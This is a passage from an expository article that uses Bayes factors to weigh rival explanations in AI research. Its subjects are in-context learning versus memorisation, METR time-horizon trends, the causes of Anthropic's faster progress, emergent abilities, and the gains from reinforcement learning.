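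Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks close to the threshold, varying only their random starting weights. Some soon formed the generalising circuit, and others still hadn't after 50,000 steps. A close race would produce such a split. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula instead implies that every network should blend the two strategies when the odds are nearly even. However, the two groups used different tasks, and nobody has yet run both tests on the same one.

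The accounts also disagree about very large numbers of tasks. Both Bayesian formulas imply that the transformer will eventually memorise as long as memorising has any advantage in loss. Extrapolating from smaller numbers, Gibson and colleagues estimate that with more than roughly 7,000 sets of probabilities their transformer would never memorise, because it lacks the capacity to store and retrieve them. Wurgaft and colleagues offer contrary evidence that even their networks trained on many tasks were still moving towards memorising when training ended. Carroll and colleagues list the question as open.

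*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) gives a third account, which needs neither competing circuits nor fitted curves. It analyses the regression task mathematically for simple models that learn only how to combine fixed features of the input. These models learn the memorising solution piece by piece, starting with its simplest polynomial terms. The first few terms are almost the same as the generalising solution, so on this view a network generalises when it has learned those terms but not yet the rest of the memorising solution.

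This account makes the surprising prediction that the shape of the task distribution matters more than the number of tasks. Turnbull and Simon trained transformers on several sets of 256 regression tasks. In two sets, both symmetric around zero, they changed only the fourth-order statistics, which roughly measure how the distribution's tails compare with those of a bell curve. When they reduced the departure from a bell curve to 30 per cent of its usual size, memorising started later than normal, and when they removed it, the transformer kept generalising until the end of training. The tables for these two sets should take about the same number of bits to store, so compressed program length does not obviously explain the difference.

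In one of their simple models, four carefully chosen tasks were enough for nearly perfect generalisation, and the model hadn't memorised them after a billion examples. A table of four tasks is very short, so a prior based on program length should hardly have penalised memorising. But this model could not learn new features, and the theory covers only linear regression. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, by contrast, fits three quite different tasks.

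Turnbull and Simon's account still involves a trade-off between loss and complexity, with complexity measured by the degree of a polynomial. There is good evidence for some trade-off of this kind, but much weaker evidence that compressed program length is the right measure of complexity or that training weighs strategies by Bayes's rule. The interventions are the best tests of those two claims, and their results mostly favour other explanations.

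Another weakness is that the analysis considers only two strategies. Gibson and colleagues identified four in their task, because a network can rely on the frequencies of single symbols or of pairs. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that their formula could be extended to cover these. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a harder case, in which networks end up with an unexpected combination of in-context learning and recall from the weights. The two strategies share parts of their circuits, so progress on one can help the other. A formula that assigns each strategy its own loss and complexity has no term for this help. It also doesn't explain how a network builds a strategy. In *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) finds the same gap in explanations based on Bayesian updating more generally.

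Nobody can list all of a large language model's possible strategies in advance, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) still applies a related Bayesian model to language models. It predicts how their behaviour changes with context length and with the strength of activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The predictions were accurate, and the behaviour sometimes changed suddenly once the combined effect of context and steering passed a threshold. But these changes happen after training, so they don't test whether Bayes's rule predicts what a model learns during training.

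## Rival curves and causes for the growth in AI capabilities

Researchers can train a small transformer hundreds of times, but the AI industry has only one history, and a short one. Its best-known record is the time horizon, METR's measure of how difficult a task an AI model can complete half the time, with difficulty expressed as the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times people on most of them. It then fits a curve for the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$:

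$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The probability of success is one half when $t=h$, so $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

According to a table in *AI Doubling Rate*, the horizon was 2.4 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. METR's original March 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

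The measurements are rough. In a 2026 review of its own method, METR found that the choice of tasks alone often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Human completion times are also noisy, and about a fifth of individual attempts differ from the task's "true" length by more than a factor of three.

### A decisive factor for a levelling-off curve

The main rival to exponential growth, or steady doubling, is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential but levels off at a ceiling. Its growth begins to slow at the inflection point, halfway up. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and dated the inflection point to 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's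 exponential.

BIC turns these errors into an approximate Bayes factor. If the errors follow a bell curve of unknown width, the best achievable likelihood is proportional to the mean squared error raised to the power $-n/2$. The sigmoid has three adjustable constants and the exponential has two, so with 15 models

$$\ln B\approx\frac{15}{2}\ln\frac{339.93}{27.37}-\frac12\ln 15\approx18.9-1.4=17.5.$$

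The Bayes factor is about $4\times10^7$ in favour of the sigmoid, which is far beyond "decisive" on Jeffreys's scale.

The number is worthless as a comparison because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the *logarithm* of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to minimise errors in the horizon itself, then scored both curves on that same measure. They call this comparison "not fair" in their list of limitations, and present the sigmoid as a plausible alternative rather than a refutation of METR.

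Another of their results shows that the scores can mislead. They also fitted a more flexible exponential model, with separate terms for a model's basic ability and its reasoning. When the reasoning term is close to zero, this becomes METR's exponential, so it should be able to fit at least as well. Yet its reported error is 2,874.67, more than eight times that of METR's exponential. That can only happen if the fitting procedure minimized something other than the reported error, and here it fitted the probability of success on individual tasks.

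### The same comparison on equal terms

METR publishes its horizons, so anyone can repeat the comparison with both curves fitted in the same way. An exponential fitted to the logarithms of the 15 horizons has a squared error within about 2 per cent of the reported 339.93, which confirms that the reported figure is in minutes squared.

| How the curves were fitted | How errors were measured | Approximate Bayes factor |
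|---|---|---|
| Exponential to logarithms, sigmoid to minutes | minutes | 40 million for the sigmoid |
| Both to minutes | minutes | 1,600 for the sigmoid |
| Both to logarithms | logarithms | 4 for the exponential |

Most of the original Bayes factor disappears when the exponential is fitted to the same target as the sigmoid. The remaining factor of 1,600 depends on assuming that errors are equally large, in minutes, for every AI model. The sigmoid's typical error is about five minutes, which is 130 times GPT-2's entire time horizon, so the curve can be very wrong about early models without penalty. That error is implausibly small for GPT-5, since a measurement that is uncertain by a factor of two could easily be off by an hour.

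METR's errors are multiplicative, so they are best measured in logarithms. On that scale an exponential is a straight line, and a sigmoid is a line that bends downwards. The logarithms of the 15 horizons bend slightly upwards, if anything. The best-fitting sigmoid therefore has a ceiling so high that, within the data, the curve is indistinguishable from the exponential. The two curves fit equally well, but BIC penalises the sigmoid by a factor of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 4, for its extra constant. Even this is too much, because a ceiling that the data don't constrain should incur almost no Occam penalty. A fair reading is that the 15 horizons are not evidence for or against a distant ceiling.

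METR gives much the same reason for not using a sigmoid. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

### What later models did

Ge and colleagues recommended judging the curves by later data. Refitting their sigmoid to the published horizons gives a ceiling of about three and a half hours. The table below compares the sigmoid with the exponential fitted to logarithms. Both curves were fitted without the last model.

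| Model | Measured horizon | Exponential | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2.4 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 0.0001 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 36 seconds | 75 seconds | 1 second |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 5.4 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 20 seconds |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 30 min | 2 h 10 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 h | 2 h 50 min | 3 h |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in the same month as the paper, and its horizon was more than three times the sigmoid's maximum. This measurement is unusually sensitive to the choice of tasks because few tasks are that long. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR used a revised set of tasks for this model, but METR (2026) found that the revision generally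 left older models' horizons within their previous margins of error. Even the lower figure is twice the sigmoid's maximum, so this particular sigmoid is wrong.

The exponential did just as badly, forecasting slightly less than the sigmoid. Its forecast was too low by a factor of more than four, which on a log scale is nearly four times its typical error. A Bayes factor comparing the two fitted curves would not have shown that both forecasts were far too low. The horizon had started to grow faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's 2026 revision, put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on compute.

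Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which multiplies an AI's basic ability by a boost from reasoning training to get its horizon. The ability and the boost each follow their own sigmoid. They dated the inflection point for basic ability to November 2024 and for reasoning to June 2026, after which growth would level off unless another breakthrough arrived. They proved that a product of staggered sigmoids can look roughly exponential for a long time, because one technology takes over as another slows.

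In their simplified version, though, growth on a log scale can only slow down. If $k$ technologies are all growing exponentially, their product grows at $k$ times the rate of one of them, and that rate drops each time a technology levels off. The simplified version therefore can't produce an increase from threefold to tenfold a year. Their fitted model allows for one by letting the reasoning boost appear only in models with reasoning training, but then the claim that growth will level off depends on assuming there is no third technology.

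The June 2026 date has now passed. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. METR needed those tasks because, as it had warned in May, its existing set could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours. Five months is too short to rule out a gentle slowdown after an inflection point, but there is no sign of the plateau yet.

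### Four curves that agree about the past

A Bayesian reanalysis on the forum LessWrong avoided the mismatch in scoring by fitting every curve to the same task results. It used the kind of model that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In this model, each AI has an ability and each task has a difficulty, which depends on how long the task takes a human plus a random amount. The random amount was so large that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was as hard for AI as a typical task nearly five times as long.

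The analyst then modelled the growth of ability over time with four curves. On a log scale, one was a straight line, two curved upwards and one levelled off. Their held-out scores differed by at most about 6 log units, and they predicted the probability of success almost equally accurately. Adding METR's older models, back to GPT-2, reduced the largest difference to about 3 log units.

Read as the logarithm of a Bayes factor, 6 would be 400 to 1. But results on related tasks aren't independent, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The forecasts differ enormously. The straight line and the two upward curves all reach a horizon of one month sooner or later, whereas the levelling-off curve almost never does. Someone who wants a forecast therefore has to rely on prior odds. (The analyst had left the choice of parameter priors to AI coding tools, and judged the results reasonable.)

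Epoch AI's comparison from April 2026 tested its eight growth curves on four measures: its own Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A single straight line did poorly on the first three. The best description was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a sudden jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models.

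Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure. To see which were really close, Epoch AI dropped one observation or block of observations at a time and checked whether the ranking changed. This check is useful because there are so few record-setting models that a single release can determine which curve ranks first.

On WeirdML, a single straight line with no acceleration did best. This test gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on this setting. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies have trained their models heavily. The WeirdML result is therefore more probable if reasoning training mainly improved the skills that companies targeted than if it sped up progress everywhere. It is difficult to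 judge how much more probable, because the WeirdML record has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and the analysis could easily have missed a real change of slope.

The fourth measure is more helpful than another well-fitting curve on the first three would have been. All eight curves describe when progress sped up, but the rival causes imply the same timing and differ in where progress should have sped up.

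### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

Before reasoning models, the main dispute was whether capability gains came mostly from more compute or from better algorithms, meaning better designs and training methods. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) used published results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. They still credited most of the overall improvement to compute, which grew even faster.

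Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind that trend, which implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the period. They removed inventions from small models one at a time and measured the loss. These experiments, together with estimates from other research, accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so it barely shows up in small experiments.

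The question "how much was due to compute?" is ambiguous when the effect of compute depends on the design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra compute alone would raise a score by 10 points, a new design alone would raise it by 2, and the two together raise it by 20. If we count compute first, it gets credit for 10 points and the design gets the other 10. If we count the design first, it gets 2 and compute gets 18. Both calculations are correct. With more data we could estimate the three numbers more precisely, but that wouldn't make one order of counting right.

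There is also a purely statistical obstacle. Let the rate of progress depend on two causes,

$$\text{rate}=a+b_1x_1+b_2x_2,$$

where $x_1$ might be spending on compute and $x_2$ the use of reasoning training. If the two always rise together, so that $x_1=x_2$, the rate depends only on the sum $b_1+b_2$. Every way of dividing that sum fits the data equally well. "Compute did everything" and "reasoning training did everything" then have a Bayes factor of exactly 1 if their parameter priors are the same, and the posterior division of credit is simply whatever the prior said about it.

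Real causes are rarely perfectly correlated, but highly correlated causes are almost as hard to separate. If two causes have correlation $r$, the standard error of each coefficient is $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. For $r=0.99$ this factor is about 7, so estimating the coefficients as precisely would take about 50 times as many observations. There aren't enough leading models for that, so an analyst has to find cases where one cause changed without the other.

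### Why did Anthropic speed up?

The most detailed attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the development of its own successors at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

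METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. This figure is a share of the acceleration, not the probability that AI caused it. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, but if it rose only to 1.1, AI would account for just 0.08. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025.

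Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to treat METR's judgement as testimony. If METR had a 0.6 chance of judging AI to be the main cause when it was and a 0.2 chance when it wasn't (both numbers are invented), the Bayes factor is 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. That should raise the factor somewhat, because such a team was less likely to reach this conclusion by mistake.

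An analyst who uses METR's judgement in this way can't also multiply in the public benchmark scores as new evidence, because METR already took them into account.

#### A late arrival of reasoning training

In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in the long-running comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic may just be going through the same acceleration that OpenAI went through a year earlier. The industry's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, but nearly all of that change came from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't roughly double until late 2025. Nobody had attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI-assisted research, because the coding agents of 2024 were too weak.

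This is a good argument because it uses the fact that two companies changed at different times. It also explains how an industry total can mislead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Their combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, largely because Anthropic made up more of the total. In the same way, the industry's best score can start rising faster when a faster-improving company takes the lead, even if no company has changed its own pace.

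If Anthropic's progress sped up because reasoning training arrived late there, its spending on reinforcement learning should have jumped shortly before late 2025, and its progress should now settle at the new, faster rate. If AI assistance is the cause, the rate should keep rising as the assistants improve, and other companies with equally good assistants should speed up too. METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers, which fits nostalgebraist's account a little better. But METR suggested that this figure could also mean that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or that Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

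METR had access to internal data on reinforcement learning and on how Anthropic divided its training compute, so METR, unlike the public, could check when the allocation changed.

#### One large jump

Another possibility is that Anthropic made one unusually large advance with its Claude Mythos model family, and that the underlying pace changed less. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the points quite well, while a jump with no change of slope did not.

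The scores of public models alone were consistent with that simpler explanation. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out, because they keep rising after the jump. Scores from after the jump are far more useful for distinguishing the two explanations than extra detail about the jump itself.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic, which attributes the jump in capabilities behind Claude Mythos Preview to human research. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. It called this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. The statement deserves weight because a company keen to advertise its products had some incentive to say the opposite. Anthropic's explanation is compatible with the view of METR, which allows for other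 causes early on and credits AI mainly with keeping the pace high afterwards.

#### More compute for experiments

METR ruled out *training* compute, but researchers also use compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

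$$\text{software progress}\propto(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

If AI makes labour ten times as productive and research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of $10^{0.55}$, or about 3.5. If research compute also rises tenfold, progress speeds up by a factor of 10, and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the speed-up on a log scale. Applying that share to METR's 80 per cent gives 44 per cent for AI's direct effect, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half.

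Whether this contradicts METR depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra compute *because* AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra compute nor the productivity gain, so both count as due to AI. Tadepalli's division applies to a different question, which is what would happen if a company kept its AI assistants but had its research compute capped. He uses it to argue for regulations of that kind. A Bayes factor can't be used to choose between the two comparisons, because they answer different questions.

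### Experiments that move one cause at a time

The AI-assistance account implies that research labour has sped up greatly, which researchers can test without looking at benchmark trends. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the size of this speedup from a doubling of overall progress. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Training compute contributes part of that progress and hasn't sped up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. After allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates roughly tenfold, with a great deal of uncertainty.

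That is a bold prediction. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. Such reports are weak evidence, because enthusiastic users might say much the same if the real speed-up were twofold.

A randomised experiment is better. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning a model (adjusting it with further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

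Random assignment separates causes that have risen together in the industry's history. Everyone had the same task and the same number of hours, so better training data, larger budgets or a change of research strategy can't explain the difference. But the pilot used only one task, which had a clear numerical goal, and both groups had AI help, so it measures the effect of moving from one model to the next, not the full effect of having AI. In the equation Tadepalli uses, a 1.8-fold gain in labour with no extra research compute would speed up software progress by a factor of about 1.4.

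Research also includes work with no numerical goal. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. A tenfold speed-up in writing and running code would not be surprising, but one in all research labour would be if that result were typical, since the slowest part of a job limits how much faster the whole can go. The next experiment should therefore include choosing what to work on as well as making a given script faster.

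Similar designs could separate the other causes. A company could train one model with its old recipe and the new amount of compute, and another with its new recipe and the old amount, to measure the effects of recipe and compute and any interaction between them. It could test reasoning training in the same way, on tasks it had not trained for. To test Tadepalli's account, a company could randomly assign research teams to one of four conditions, with the older or newer AI model and a small or large budget for experiments. If better AI speeds up teams on the small budget almost as much as those on the large one, research compute is not what limits them.

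## Where a model's new ability came from

Researchers can investigate where one model's ability came from more easily than why a whole industry sped up, because they can experiment on the model directly.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and larger models have, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models. On tasks such as arithmetic and translation, accuracy stayed low as models grew and then rose sharply. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) summarises that work and the 2023 reply by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, which attributed the sudden jumps to the way researchers scored the answers.

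Steady improvement can look like a leap when a test gives no partial credit. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. As the chance of getting each token right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most, but not all, leaps disappeared when they used smoother measures.

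In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) proposed a third account, in which a model's size changes its odds of gaining the ability, and luck during training determines whether it does. The three accounts imply different results from training many models of the same size and varying only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights.

| Account | Many runs at one size, near the jump | The same runs on a smoother measure |
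|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | nearly all have the ability, or nearly all lack it | little spread, and the jump between sizes remains |
| Scoring artefact | scores may split if the scoring is all-or-nothing | one cluster, which shifts gradually with size |
| Chance | two clusters, with more successes at larger sizes | two clusters remain |

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed a high cluster and a low one. A plot of a single run per size will therefore show a sudden jump or a smooth rise depending on whether neighbouring points come from different clusters or the same one. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs scoring above 20 per cent mostly rose gradually.

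The distribution itself changed abruptly only once, when the networks went from two layers to three and successful runs first appeared. So a minimum size exists, much as Wei's group supposed, but it can be well below the size at which most runs succeed.

The clusters remained on a smoother measure, the model's loss on the worst token in each answer. Zhao and colleagues also found them in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. They scrambled its last attention layer and its output layer, then retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some runs scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the right format. Others scored 25 per cent or more, where 25 per cent is the score expected from guessing. A statistical test rejected a single cluster at $p<0.001$, even when the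 measure was loss rather than accuracy. Answering in the right format is a modest ability, though, and scrambling two layers of an existing model before training it further is only a stand-in for training a large model from scratch 80 times, which nobody can afford.

### One population of runs or two?

Comparing one cluster with two requires a Bayes factor rather than a p-value, and Zhao and colleagues' text gives only part of the information needed to calculate it. For example, about a quarter of 250 runs failed in one setting of a counting task. Two clusters could produce that failure rate, but so could a single cluster with scores spread smoothly across the pass mark. The hypotheses differ in how many runs should score in the middle.

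So suppose, with invented figures, that 80 runs get scores between 0 and 1 on a continuous measure. Thirty land in the bottom third of the range, 5 in the middle and 45 at the top. The two-group hypothesis says that a run acquires the ability with unknown probability $q$, uniform from 0 to 1 beforehand, and that one run in ten ends up in the middle whatever $q$ is. For the runs in the order they came, this gives

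$$P(D\mid\text{two groups})=0.9^{75}\times0.1^{5}\int_0^1q^{45}(1-q)^{30}\,dq\approx6.2\times10^{-32}.$$

The smooth hypothesis says only that the scores have a single peak. The middle third then can't be less probable than both of the outer thirds. Under that restriction, the best fit gives the bottom and middle thirds 17.5/80 each and the top third 45/80:

$$P(D\mid\text{one population})\le\left(\tfrac{17.5}{80}\right)^{35}\left(\tfrac{45}{80}\right)^{45}\approx4.5\times10^{-35}.$$

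The Bayes factor is at least 1,400 in favour of two groups. This calculation gives the smooth hypothesis an advantage, because its probabilities were chosen after the data were known, with no Occam penalty applied.

The Bayes factor is sensitive to the one-in-ten assumption. If the two-group hypothesis had put one run in five in the middle, it would have predicted 16 runs there, and the factor would be only about 6. The number of runs matters even more, and most published scaling curves have only one run per size. Ten runs that split 4, 1 and 5, close to the same proportions, give a factor of almost exactly 1.

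A single population that varies smoothly on one scale can also look like two groups on another. If the log odds of a right answer follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation above about 1.4, converting them to probabilities produces two peaks. Zhao and colleagues found clusters in loss as well as in accuracy, which makes this explanation less likely for their runs.

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of nine models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs. They learned copying early and multi-step arithmetic late. Chance alone would have produced different orders, so it seems to affect when a model gains an ability but usually not the order in which it gains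 them. However, the tasks differ so much in difficulty that the correlation could be 0.81 even if chance played a large part. The agreement also broke down when Liu and colleagues measured progress relative to each model's own best score.

### Transplanting attention

Training a model many times can show that it gains an ability by chance, but not what it learned. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked inside the Pythia models, which have copies saved throughout training and ten runs per size, each with a different random seed. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. In a typical run, the probability of the right answer jumped between two consecutive saved copies.

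A transformer's attention heads determine which earlier tokens it draws on at each step. Baherwani and colleagues gave the same input to copies of the model from just before and just after the jump in performance. They then made 16 heads in the earlier copy use the later copy's attention patterns, changing nothing else. This closed most of the performance gap between the two copies.

If the ability had needed many parts of the network to mature together, moving a few attention patterns should have had little effect. The result is much more probable if attention was the bottleneck and the other necessary parts were already in place. It is hard to judge how much more probable, because the researchers tried the heads one at a time and kept those that raised the right answer's probability most, so some improvement was likely from the selection alone. Also, most of a copying task is finding the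 right token, which an attention pattern that points at that token has already done.

Their second kind of experiment avoids the selection problem. They trained small transformers on artificial tasks with a known correct attention pattern. On one task, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but the same network learned the task from the same data in under 1,000 steps when they nudged its attention towards the correct pattern. It is still unclear whether this holds for sophisticated abilities, since the language models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple.

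### What reinforcement learning adds

Reasoning training, which featured in the dispute over faster progress, rewards correct answers and can double a model's score. But a model that goes from solving a problem once in a hundred attempts to solving it half the time hasn't necessarily learned anything new about the problem.

Researchers give both the starting model and the trained model many attempts at each problem, and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the starting model already had, that model should catch up as attempts increase. Problems that only the trained model solves should then be rare, and chance should produce about as many that only the starting model solves. If training adds abilities, the starting model should keep failing some problems that the trained model solves, even with more attempts.

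Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the pattern that the "brings out" account predicts. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the starting model got 10.2 per cent of single attempts right and solved 69.1 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts. After 450 steps of reinforcement learning, the model got 28.3 per cent of single attempts right but solved fewer of the problems within 256 attempts, 63.9 per cent.

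With many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues read the working behind the rarest successes on the 2024 contest. The starting model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Programming problems, where a lucky guess is nearly impossible, showed the same general pattern.

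The studies since then disagree. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models, all of which could already reason at length. Some of the gain came because a model that runs out of tokens scores zero, and reinforcement learning often taught it to answer in time. When the starting model had enough tokens, the trained one was right more often on problems that both could solve. Problems the starting model could not solve added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test.

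*AuXSpec* (2026) reports the opposite for a model that writes formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program should do. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 289 of 300 problems, while its starting model solved 257.

| Study | Problems | Solved only by the trained model | Solved only by the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 30 from AIME 2024 | 0 | 4 |
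| Yue and colleagues | about 50 in programming | 1 | 4 |
| Yang | 300 in physics, for 18 pairs of models | 128 | 153 |
| *AuXSpec* | 300 specifications | 33 | 1 |

(Yang's row counts only cases where the losing model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong.)

The 33 to 1 split in the last row gives a Bayes factor of about 14 million against an even split, using a uniform prior on the share of one-sided wins, as for the question pairs in the memorisation test. That doesn't settle the dispute, because neither explanation predicts an even split. If reinforcement learning had raised the chance of success on those 33 problems from one in a thousand to one in ten, it would have brought out an existing ability, and the counts would look much the same as if it had created a new one. For a single problem, 256 failures in a row are only 1.3 times as probable if the starting model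 can never solve it as if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Raising that factor to 10 would take about 2,300 failures in a row, or about 23,000 if the success rate were one in ten thousand.

Yang examined 121 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. The starting model solved 87 of them when he gave it 56 more attempts. When he generated the answers again, the trained model was no longer the only one to solve another 22. In 9 more, the difference came from how the models had written the answer. The remaining 3 showed a real difference in ability. A remainder this small is about what one would expect if eight attempts often miss a problem that the model can occasionally solve.

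The *AuXSpec* result is still credible, even though physics came out differently. *AuXSpec* cites earlier work in which long reinforcement learning expanded the range of solvable problems most where the starting model was weak. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training with a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond its starting point. The answer may differ between tasks. However, Yang tested a successor to ProRL, the best-known project on prolonged training. On physics, that model's entire gain at its own token limit came from finishing within that limit.

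### One forced word

Adding more test questions wouldn't help much in choosing between the two accounts. Under both, the trained model should beat its starting model on the next question by about the same margin. Each new result therefore has a Bayes factor of about 1, and the product of ten thousand such factors is still about 1. A larger test would give a more precise estimate of the gain, but the size of the gain isn't in dispute.

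Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, instead changed how the starting model began its answers. Reinforcement learning had raised the share of correct attempts on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The trained model usually began with the word "Alright", so they made the starting model begin with that word and let it write the rest itself. This raised its score to 13.2 per cent, achieving about 35 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning.

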